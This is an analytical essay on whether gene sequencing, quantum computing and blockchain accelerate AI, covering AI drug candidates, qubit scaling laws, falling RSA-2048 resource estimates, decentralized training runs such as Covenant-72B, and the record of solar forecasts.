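Cheap sequencing has been essential to some AI systems in biology. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The 2020 version first looks for related proteins from other species in databases that hold billions of sequences, most of them from next-generation machines. Two positions that tend to change together as the protein evolves probably touch when it folds, because a change at one requires a matching change at the other. AlphaFold also had to learn from about 170,000 protein structures, which cheap sequencing could not have supplied. Laboratories had worked these out by experiment over nearly fifty years.

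Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released with several partners in 2025, depends on sequencing even more directly. It learns like a language model, but predicts the next base of DNA instead of the next fragment of text, and it trained on about 9 trillion bases from across the living world. Sequencing that much DNA even once would have cost about $48 billion at NHGRI's 2001 rate, compared with about $54,000 at its 2022 rate. The falling cost of sequencing is therefore a case of one fast-improving technology making an AI system possible.

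This is not enough to support the convergence claim, which is that sequencing speeds up AI in general. Systems such as ChatGPT learn from text, code and images, and from practice on tasks that a person or a program can grade. DNA sequences contain nothing about writing software or running an office, and cheaper sequencing doesn't make chips or electricity cheaper. Methods have mostly passed from AI to genomics. For example, Evo 2's training task came from language models.

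AI can't explain the fall in sequencing costs. The steepest decline ended in 2011, a year before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, and costs have fallen more slowly since. Some sequencing machines now use neural networks to turn raw signals into bases, which improves accuracy, but costs have not collapsed again.

### AI and drug development

AI might help more with the slow stages of drug development than cheap sequencing did. By October 2026, however, American regulators had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy with an interest in the field.

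The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the patients were split among several doses and a placebo, and larger trials often fail to repeat the results of small, short ones. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had begun treatment in a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval. The company plans to enrol 320 people.

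Another drug may reach the market first, although it is less clearly an AI discovery. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for an existing drug that works the same way. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA decision is due in mid-March 2027. The pill's inventors relied on physics simulations of how tightly a molecule binds, and they chose a protein that another company had already shown to be a good target, although some news outlets called the pill AI-designed.

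Evidence on the success rates of AI-discovered drugs is thin. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today* in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, the first trials in people, which mainly test safety, compared with a historical average of 40 to 65%. In Phase II, where researchers look for signs that a drug works, about 40% succeeded, much the same as other drugs. If those rates held, about a third of AI-discovered candidates would pass both phases, compared with about a fifth of ordinary ones. That would be a valuable improvement, but the estimate is based on few molecules. The gain so far comes entirely from the safety stage, and AI has not yet made it noticeably easier to predict which drugs will work.

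Companies also report that AI has cut the discovery stage from four or five years to between 12 and 18 months. If they are right, and the whole process normally takes ten to fifteen years, AI would shorten it by about a quarter. The trials would still take as long as before. Each patient in the rentosertib trial will be treated for 52 weeks, and its lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of Phase III to final approval, "under favorable conditions".

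## Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems with two states, such as two energy levels of an ion. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 qubits take about a quadrillion. But measuring the qubits yields only n ordinary bits and destroys the rest of the information. A quantum computer is therefore faster only where an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. Researchers know such algorithms for a few kinds of problem, mainly simulating molecules and materials and breaking some forms of encryption.

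Qubits are also far more error-prone than transistors. On the best machines, roughly one in a thousand two-qubit operations fails, and the most valuable calculations need billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them repeatedly for errors. Extra physical qubits allow more corrections but also introduce more errors, so a larger code helps only if the error rate p of each component is below a threshold p_th. Below the threshold, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d is the code's "distance". Codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct one, two and three errors respectively. If p is a tenth of p_th, each increase of 2 in distance cuts the logical error rate about tenfold.

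### Rose's law and Neven's law

In 2003 Geordie Rose, a founder of the Canadian company D-Wave, predicted that the number of qubits in a quantum computer would double every year. D-Wave had one working qubit at the time, and in 2020 it released a machine with about 5,000. Yearly doubling would have produced 131,072. The number actually doubled about every 17 months on average, with slower growth in the later years.

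D-Wave's machines are also annealers, which settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution to an optimisation problem. They have no practical way to correct errors over a long calculation. The programmable machines that could eventually run any quantum algorithm have far fewer qubits, and their makers don't always want more. In December 2023 IBM announced a chip with 1,121 qubits and another with 133 qubits and much lower error rates. It built its next computers around the 133-qubit chip, which is a step backwards by the qubit count that Rose's law tracks.

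Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, proposed a much steeper law in 2019. Quanta Magazine's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* reports that in December 2018 Google's researchers could reproduce a calculation from their best quantum chip on a laptop. A month later, they needed a powerful desktop computer to do the same for an improved chip, and by February they needed a million processors. Neven concluded that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a "doubly exponential" rate.

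One of the two exponentials is the improvement of the chips. The other is the cost of simulating them. If a chip has n qubits, a brute-force simulation has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. If n itself doubles every T years from a starting value n₀, the cost of the simulation grows as

2^(n₀ × 2^(t/T)).

Simulating a quantum chip on a conventional computer takes about a thousand numbers for 10 qubits, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40, although the chip has only quadrupled in size. Being hard to simulate also doesn't make a machine useful, since no supercomputer could follow every molecule in a cup of tea either.

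The computing power needed to simulate a quantum computer also depends on the algorithm used. Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, told Quanta Magazine that improvements in ordinary computers and algorithms made it hard for him to call the trend doubly exponential. Later in 2019, as Neven had expected, Google claimed that its 53-qubit chip had beaten the best supercomputers. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for the same task, but IBM replied that it would need only two and a half days.

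IBM had a similar experience in 2026. On 30 July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had used 70 logical qubits to finish a task in about 15 minutes that would take ordinary computers infeasibly long. The task, sampling the output of a random-looking circuit, has no practical use but is supposed to be hard to simulate. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 of IBM's published outputs in 37.3 minutes on 256 Nvidia chips (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). Because IBM had arranged its qubits in an open chain, they could work along the chain instead of forward in time, and so had to store only about 2³⁵ numbers at once instead of 2⁷⁰. They project that producing samples as good as IBM's would have taken 10.6 minutes.

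The IBM team then closed the chain into a ring of 64 qubits, which puts the new circuit out of reach of that method. In the revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that better simulation methods will probably change the estimate for this circuit too. Within weeks, classical simulation of the earlier circuit had gone from "infeasible" to taking minutes, which shrank the advantage that Neven's law measures even though IBM's processor stayed the same.

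### Sevilla and Riedel's extrapolation

Sevilla and Riedel, in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, used error rates as well as qubit counts. They collected data on 52 machines announced between 2003 and the first half of 2020, including 40 with a published error rate. Their main forecast used only superconducting machines, the kind Google and IBM build, and only those that set a record, which typically left 11 data points for qubit counts and six for error rates. They fitted a straight line to each set on a logarithmic scale, extended both lines, and repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the forecast dates varied.

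To combine the two trends they invented an index, the "generalized logical qubit". A machine with N physical qubits and a two-qubit error rate p scores

N × [4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / p) + 1]⁻².

Here 10⁻² is the approximate threshold for the surface code, the usual error-correcting code for superconducting chips, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the logical error rate they considered acceptable. With an error rate of 0.1%, the expression in brackets equals 63, so one logical qubit requires 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits.

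They defined proof-of-concept fault tolerance as a score above 1. Their other milestone was a score of 4,100, which estimates at the time suggested would be enough to break RSA-2048. This widely used encryption standard relies on the difficulty of factoring a 617-digit number. Reaching a score of 4,100 at a 0.1% error rate would take about 16 million physical qubits.

| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
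|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1 (proof of concept) | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Score of 4,100 (RSA-2048) | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel regarded these dates as optimistic. They had extrapolated only from record-setting machines, ignored a possible trade-off between having many qubits and having good ones, and assumed that both exponential trends would continue. They therefore put most weight on the early dates, and concluded that proof-of-concept fault tolerance was unlikely (under 5%) before 2026 and breaking RSA-2048 was unlikely before 2039. (Their closing summary gives 2024 for the proof of concept, but the abstract and the model both give 2026.)

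The 2026 forecast was right by its own definition. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024, would score less than 0.03 even with an error rate of 0.1%, which is better than Google reported. To score 1, it would need an error rate of about one in ten million.

Google's Willow chip achieved what many physicists would call a proof of concept. Each increase in the code's distance roughly halved the logical error rate, so the components' error rates were below the threshold needed for larger codes to help. Someone who read only the words "proof-of-concept" in Sevilla and Riedel's forecast would have expected this at least a year later than it happened. However, Google had stored a logical qubit but had not computed with it at the reliability the forecast required.

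The successful forecast is also weak evidence for the exponential model, since anyone who expected quantum computing to stall would have made the same prediction. The model was sensitive to the starting year of its data. When Sevilla and Riedel fitted it only to data from 2014 onwards, the early dates came much sooner.

### The falling estimate for breaking RSA

While hardware improved, theorists kept lowering their estimates of the size of the machine needed to break RSA-2048. The estimate was about a billion physical qubits in 2010, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, report that it later fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025. They attribute even lower estimates to codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware.

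*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the requirement to below 100,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that distant qubits interact. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting qubits built to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
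|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Superconducting, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month |
| Neutral atoms, 2026 | about 10,000 | months or longer |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last three designs assume hardware that is harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, with wiring that can't lie flat on a chip, and that its codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out which errors have occurred. The cat-qubit estimate roughly doubles, to 45,000, if the qubits can hold off the type of error they are designed to suppress for only about an hour.

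Even between the 2019 and 2025 estimates, which make similar assumptions about hardware, counting qubits misses most of the progress. In 2019 Google had 53 qubits and the estimated requirement was 20 million, a gap of about 377,000-fold. In 2025 it had 105 and the estimated requirement was one million, a gap of about 9,500-fold. Better algorithms and error correction narrowed the gap by a factor of 20 and additional qubits by a factor of two, for a total of about 40.

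Sevilla and Riedel set their target for breaking RSA-2048 at a score of 4,100 on their index. By the 2025 estimate, a machine with a million qubits and a 0.1% error rate could break it, yet that machine would score only about 250. If the score grows at a constant rate between their two milestones, lowering the target to 250 moves their median date from 2050 to about 2043 and their 5% date from 2039 to about 2035. This correction is rough, but it makes their claim that RSA-2048 would probably be safe until 2039 look weaker, even if their hardware trends are right.

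### Hardware in late 2026

The best error-correction result so far comes from Helios, a 98-qubit machine made by the American-British company Quantinuum. Its qubits are charged barium atoms, and it can bring any two of them together. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored logical qubits for 20 rounds of error checks. They measured about 550 errors per million rounds at distance 3, 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, so the error rate fell roughly twelvefold with each step. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* gives 772 errors per million rounds for Willow in comparable tests.

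The figure of five is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, and the team's uncertainty range is three to nine. A distance-7 logical qubit takes 73 physical qubits, so Helios has room for only one. The team ran operations on pairs of logical qubits at distance 5, with about 70 errors per million operations. However, it used only a restricted set of operations that ordinary computers can simulate easily. A useful machine would have to perform the harder operations outside that set equally well. It would also have to correct errors while the calculation is running, whereas Quantinuum analysed its error data afterwards.

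If the twelvefold improvement per step continued for seven more steps, to distance 21, a logical qubit would have about one error in seven trillion rounds and require 661 physical qubits. At that ratio, the 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048, which uses about 1,400 logical qubits, would need roughly 925,000 physical qubits. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the work, said in a statement quoted by Live Science that a scaled-up version could do useful fault-tolerant computation with fewer than a million. Nobody knows whether the improvement per step would hold in a machine nearly 10,000 times larger.

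IBM used the term "logical qubit" for something weaker than Quantinuum did, so its 70 logical qubits don't show that it is far ahead of Quantinuum, which had one. IBM encoded 70 qubits in 97, which is enough to detect many errors but not to correct them, so the researchers threw away every run in which a check failed. In the revised experiment they kept about one run in 2,600. The share of good runs shrinks as circuits grow, and Martiel and colleagues write that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

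Neutral-atom machines developed later and have advanced quickly. They ran their first digital circuits in 2022, and soon afterwards ran error-corrected algorithms on up to hundreds of atoms. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in a single array, but did not run a calculation linking them. Operations on atoms and ions are slow. *The Pinnacle Architecture* assumes one round of error checks per millisecond for trapped ions. At that rate, a million ions would take up to three months to break RSA-2048, even with a tenth of the error rate of superconducting qubits, a million of which would take eight hours.

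### ARK's exclusion of quantum computing

ARK Invest doesn't include quantum computing among its innovation platforms because, judging by Google's qubit count, it considers the fall in costs modest. Winton doesn't expect anyone to break RSA encryption until the mid-2040s, and he thinks the 2050s are more likely, assuming that qubits double every three years.

Google's qubit count is a poor measure of this progress. It leaves out the fall in the number of qubits needed and the drop from 772 errors per million rounds to five in under two years, though those two error rates come from different kinds of machine. If the count doubled every three years from 105 in 2024, it would reach 10,000 around 2044, 100,000 around 2054 and a million around 2064. With the same hardware trend, the choice of design therefore changes the date when a machine has enough qubits by twenty years.

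Still, ARK is probably right to exclude quantum computing. It wants platforms that already make economic sense in several industries, and no quantum computer has yet done commercially valuable work that an ordinary one could not do more cheaply. Breaking RSA would not add much to economic output, since its main effect would be to make companies and governments pay for new encryption. Simulating molecules could be worth much more, but like breaking RSA, it needs large error-corrected machines.

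### Whether quantum computers would speed up AI

Training a neural network means doing simple arithmetic on an enormous amount of data, which is close to the worst case for a quantum computer. A 2009 algorithm solves certain systems of linear equations in exponentially fewer steps than an ordinary computer, but only once the data is in a quantum state. Loading N numbers into that state takes about N steps, which cancels the exponential speedup. The 2025 design for breaking RSA-2048 would perform about 6.5 billion of its most demanding logical operations in five days, or 15,000 a second. If it loaded one fragment of text per operation, reading a training set of 10 trillion fragments once would take 21 years.

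Slow operations also undermine the more modest speedups for search and optimisation, where a quantum computer may need √N steps instead of N. If each step took one operation, the quantum computer would beat a single RTX 4090 graphics card, which does 83 trillion calculations a second, only on problems that take both machines more than four days. Against 100,000 cards, that threshold would rise to more than a thousand years.

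In 2024 Joseph Bowles and two colleagues at Xanadu, a Canadian quantum computing company, compared 12 popular quantum learning models with standard machine learning on 160 small datasets. They simulated the quantum models on ordinary computers. The standard methods did better overall, and removing entanglement, the quantum link between qubits, often left the quantum models just as accurate. Results on such small datasets don't rule out a quantum advantage at larger scales.

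*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google, describes proven exponential advantages for quantum learning when the data consists of quantum states taken directly from an experiment. It also cites a 2025 demonstration of a trainable quantum model that generates outputs that ordinary computers are thought unable to produce efficiently. Neither result concerns text, images or code. The review warns that models which are easy to train may also be easy to simulate, and that better ordinary algorithms have overturned earlier claims of quantum advantage.

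*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about ordinary data. Its algorithm reads one example at a time, applies a small rotation to the qubits and discards the example, so it never stores the dataset. The rotations gradually build a quantum state that encodes the answer. The paper proves that, for certain classification problems, an ordinary computer reading the same stream would need exponentially more memory. In numerical tests on film reviews and gene-activity data, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced between 10,000 and a million times as many stored numbers.

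This advantage is in memory, though, and AI developers mainly need more calculations. Loading the data still takes time proportional to its size. Zhao and colleagues concede that an ordinary computer with enough memory to hold the data might well be faster. The film reviews fit on a laptop, and the team compared its method with general-purpose techniques, not with modern language models. The team also predicted the quantum results mathematically, because simulating deep circuits on 60 qubits is impractical and no existing machine could run them.

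### AI in quantum research

AI already helps people build quantum computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit is a neural network decoder, and Tomašev and colleagues report that its successor decodes large error-correcting codes in less than a microsecond per round. They also describe neural networks that tune the pulses controlling qubits and search for new codes.

The gain isn't always large. Lavasani and colleagues tried two neural decoders on the Helios data. At distance 5, one failed in 37 of 21,600 runs and the other in 29. The best conventional decoder failed in 17, but it is generally too slow to use during a calculation. Another conventional decoder failed in 18 and was fast enough to keep up with the machine.

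Language models now also contribute to the theory. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used them to search for more efficient circuits, and reduced the number of resource-intensive Toffoli operations from about 6.5 billion in the 2025 design to below one billion. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents translated the factoring algorithm into a form whose correctness a computer can check.

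Such work could lead to useful quantum computers sooner, which could improve simulations of materials for chips or batteries. These simulations are probably the most plausible way for quantum computing to speed up AI, but manufacturers would still have to make the new materials and build factories to use them.

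## Blockchain

ARK leaves quantum computing out of its innovation platforms but includes blockchain, which in 2019 it expected historians to rate above every other new technology. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which record transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter every later block too. The computers also need a way to agree on the next block without trusting one another. In bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, they compete by "mining", which means guessing numbers until a guess gives the new block a fingerprint below a set target. The winner adds the block and collects new bitcoins. To rewrite the ledger, a cheat would have to guess faster than everyone else combined. In Ethereum and most newer blockchains, computers that deposit their own coins take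 turns adding blocks instead, and can lose coins if they cheat.

### What the curves measure

People point to exponential growth in token prices, mining, users, transaction capacity and stablecoin supply. Only transaction capacity measures how well the technology performs.

Token prices measure demand. Perly's *Stablecoin supply chart* puts stablecoins at $305 billion, or 11.22% of the value of all cryptoassets, which implies a total of about $2.7 trillion. The total value of cryptoassets was roughly $270 billion in May 2019 and more than $4 trillion in October 2025. Cheaper chips let the same money buy more calculations, but if the price of bitcoin rises tenfold, the same money buys a tenth as much bitcoin and the ledger works as it did before.

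Bitcoin miners were making about 943 quintillion guesses a second in late 2025, a figure cited in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is nearly a thousand times as many as in early 2016, or a doubling about once a year. This growth is faster than Moore's law, but it did not let bitcoin process more transactions, because the software resets the difficulty about every two weeks to keep new blocks appearing roughly every ten minutes. More mining does make the ledger more expensive to attack. Better mining chips account for some of the growth, but competition led miners to use the chips' efficiency to make more guesses rather than to run the ledger more cheaply.

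The number of users is another measure of demand, but users are hard to count because one person can create thousands of addresses for free. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in the field, estimated in 2025 that 716 million people owned cryptoassets but only 40 to 70 million used them in a given month.

Transaction capacity is the blockchain trend that most resembles Moore's law. Bitcoin can handle about seven transactions a second. Andreessen Horowitz put the combined traffic of the major blockchains at 3,400 a second in 2025, over 100 times as much as five years earlier, a doubling about every nine months. Visa averaged about 7,400 a second in 2024. Designers achieved much of this growth in blockchain traffic by relying on fewer, more powerful computers, or by processing transactions elsewhere and recording only a summary on the main ledger. Both methods usually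 require users to trust a smaller group of operators. An ordinary database run by one company would be faster still, so the relevant measure of progress is how fast a ledger can run without a single trusted owner.

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with assets such as cash and government debt. The supply of stablecoins measures demand for digital dollars. According to the Chiang Rai Times' *Stablecoins Reshape Finance in Thailand and Southeast Asia*, supply rose from $6.8 billion in 2020 to $273 billion in 2026. Almost all that growth came before the autumn of 2025, while supply was doubling roughly once a year. The Block's *Stablecoin supply drops $14.2 billion in largest contraction since 2022 bear market* (2026) reports that by November 2026 supply had fallen back to just under $280 billion, about its level of September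 2025. Another year of growth at the earlier rate would have taken it past $500 billion.

### A tenth of world GDP

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey of executives and experts in information technology on when 10% of world GDP would be "stored on blockchain technology". The average answer among 816 responses was 2027, and 57.9% expected it by 2025. The average excludes answers of "never", which makes the change look sooner and more certain than the full set of answers does.

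The question is also confused, because GDP is what the world produces in a year, and nobody can store that on a ledger. The Forum evidently meant the value of assets held on blockchains relative to GDP, since it got its starting figure of 0.025% by dividing the total worth of bitcoin, which it put at $20 billion, by a world GDP of $80 trillion. The $20 billion was too high. About 14 million bitcoins existed at the time, at around $250 each, so they were worth some $3.5 billion.

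By the Forum's measure, today's $2.7 trillion of cryptoassets is about 2.3% of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion. The majority who said 2025 were wrong, since cryptoassets were worth less than 4% of world GDP even at their peak that October. For the average answer to come true, they would have to more than quadruple in value by the end of 2027. The share has still risen enormously from 0.025%, but much of that rise comes from bitcoin's higher price. If only stablecoins count, because they represent money people already use, the share is about 0.25%.

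Others repeated the forecast without its caveats. Deloitte's *Blockchain* said that a majority of experts expected at least 10% by 2025, and a later industry report summarized by Unlock Blockchain still offered 10% by 2027 as a possibility. The survey's respondents were also too hopeful about driverless cars, which 78% expected to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads by 2025.

PwC's *Time for trust* (2020) predicted that most businesses would be using blockchain in some form by 2025, and that it would add $422 billion to world GDP that year and $1.76 trillion in 2030. Most businesses plainly don't use it, but the GDP forecast is harder to check because nobody measures how much output would have been lost without blockchains.

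### ARK's ranking

Winton gave blockchain a score of 7 out of 10 and neural networks a 6, the same as computers and the internet. He wrote that only blockchain would bring "an upheaval more momentous" than computers, the internet or the car. He expected blockchain and neural networks each to eventually create more than $10 trillion of market value, in blockchain's case as cryptoassets.

By market value, the measure ARK used, cryptoassets have grown about tenfold since then and are a little over a quarter of the way to $10 trillion. AI has done better by this measure, with Nvidia alone reaching $5 trillion in October 2025, more than all cryptoassets together have ever been worth. The gap in use is even wider. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT that month, less than three years after its release, while Andreessen Horowitz estimated that cryptoassets had at most 70 million monthly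 users 16 years after bitcoin began.

Investment in equipment shows the same gap. Epoch AI values all the machines and sites used for bitcoin mining at about $30 billion. *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* (Comben, 2026) puts the cost of a single one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and several companies are building sites of that size.

Winton gave 9 of his 48 points for new technologies to blockchain and a related entry, "frictionless value transfer". Roughly a fifth of the productivity wave he predicted therefore depends on technologies that have so far changed little outside finance. Historians might still come to agree with his ranking, and he did say that his score for neural networks could be too low.

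### TradeLens and stablecoin payments

TradeLens was probably the best-known attempt to use a blockchain in industry. The shipping company Maersk and IBM launched it in 2018 so that carriers, ports and customs offices could share documents about each container. In November 2022 they announced its closure. Maersk said the platform worked but was not commercially viable because the industry as a whole had not joined. The difficulty was persuading Maersk's competitors to share data on a system it had helped create, and a faster or cheaper ledger would not have solved that. The Australian stock exchange halted its blockchain project in the same month and wrote off around A$250 million.

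Stablecoins have succeeded where these projects failed, largely because one person can start using them without waiting for an industry to agree. CoinGape's *USDT Hits $183B and USDC Holds $73B* (2026) puts the market at $302 billion in October 2026, a wider count than The Block's. Two coins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up more than 85% of that total. Visa now lets businesses fund international payouts in USDC through Visa Direct. Transfers settle at any hour, which matters most in countries with slow banks or unstable currencies.

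Chiang Rai Times reports $10.9 trillion in stablecoin transactions for 2025, after adjustments meant to remove transfers that aren't genuine activity. That figure still includes trading in other cryptoassets as well as payments for goods, wages and remittances. The data firm Artemis surveyed payment companies in early 2025 and found stablecoin payments running at about $72 billion a year. The survey missed some companies and the business has grown since, but payments were probably still a small fraction of the $10.9 trillion.

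### Training AI on scattered computers

The convergence claim holds only if blockchains speed up AI, and the most direct way they could do so would be to gather computing power for training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over several of their own data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible run of the first kind, using ten gigawatts across a dozen sites. A company that owns all the computers can trust them, so it has no use for a blockchain.

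Training over the internet is harder because home and office connections are slow. Computers normally exchange their changes to the model after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) this way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed. The solution is for the computers to communicate less often and send less data each time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run so far. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and held a full copy of the model. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then sent out only the largest changes to their copies, compressed more than 146-fold, and kept a record of the rest to add in later. Combining everyone's changes took another 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. At least 70 participants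 joined over the whole run, but an average of only 17 contributed to each round.

The table compares xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, with three models trained over the internet. Compute for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B is calculated as six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| Model | Parameters | Text fragments | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
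| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Grok 4 | not published | not published | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026) estimates in *ImportAI 449* that it ran on about 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

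Orion-100B is a larger model, trained in a much smaller run. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that his company split the model itself among 16 separate chips, so that no participant needs room for all of it. The company trained three such copies at once, on 48 chips in total, and stopped after two days because of the cost. The chips trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached in one place. The result is promising, but the company rented all the chips itself and has not yet shown that the method works with strangers' machines.

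Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, the two would meet in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, and recruiting much more from volunteers would be hard. Paying people with tokens might attract more computing power. If a network drew as much equipment as bitcoin has, but in AI chips, it could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations.

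This is the best argument that blockchains could matter to AI, but bitcoin's miners earn a token that investors already want, while a training network has to find buyers for its token or its models. Growth since Covenant-72B also looks slow. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger successor, but no finished model seems to have followed. The run announced at the network's conference in September was for an 8-billion-parameter model and cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

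Even in Covenant-72B, the blockchain, called Bittensor, only coordinated the participants and handled their rewards. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's changes reduced the model's errors, and whether they helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which exposes copying. Participants sent the changes through ordinary storage rented from the internet company Cloudflare. A blockchain is therefore useful for letting strangers join and get paid without a company in charge, but the training method would work just as well with approved participants paid by bank transfer.

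Bitcoin's existing machines can't run AI models, because their chips can only make the guesses that mining requires. But mining companies have large electricity connections, which AI developers badly want. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the mining company IREN $9.7 billion over five years for AI computing. These connections, which don't depend on blockchain technology, may well be mining's most valuable contribution to AI so far.

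### Payments between AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching websites or placing orders, and some of those actions cost money. CoinGape reports that Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, predicted that as many as a trillion agents will make payments in USDT within 15 years. Tether profits from every dollar of USDT in circulation, and Ardoino was describing a hope rather than extrapolating from a measured trend.

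Stablecoins can make sense for tiny payments. Phase, a network that lets agents browse through people's phones, plans to charge 0.5 USDT per 1,000 requests, or a twentieth of a cent each. A card payment typically costs the seller about 30 cents plus a percentage, so charging a card for each request would lose money. But the seller could take $20 in advance and deduct from the balance, as AI companies do when selling access to their models. A blockchain has an advantage mainly when an agent makes a one-time purchase from a seller it has no account with.

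For larger purchases, agents can use their owners' cards and bank accounts. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, sets rules for proving that a person authorized an agent's purchase. It covers cards and bank transfers as well as stablecoins. Easier payments might let agents do more useful work, but they would not reduce the cost of training new models.

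## Solar panels and the accuracy of trend forecasts

Solar power is probably the best-known case in which simple extrapolation beat expert forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) put the 1956 price of solar panels at $256 per watt of capacity, measured in full sun, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price was $0.82 per watt, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation.

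The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In 2000, according to Energy Bulletin, the IEA expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. The world had more than 700 gigawatts in 2020.

pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the main scenario in the IEA's 2018 outlook had yearly solar installations declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035. Installations had grown by roughly 30% a year over the previous decade, from under 7 gigawatts to about 100. Six more years at that rate would have brought them to about 500 gigawatts in 2024, and the actual figure was around 600.

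The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plots each IEA solar outlook against later installations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses his chart to argue against predictions that AI progress is about to level off. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant installations from there.

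The 2025 outlook looks similar. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives average additions of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year in the outlook's two scenarios, close to what the world already installs. This time the projection may be right, since yearly installations have to level off eventually.

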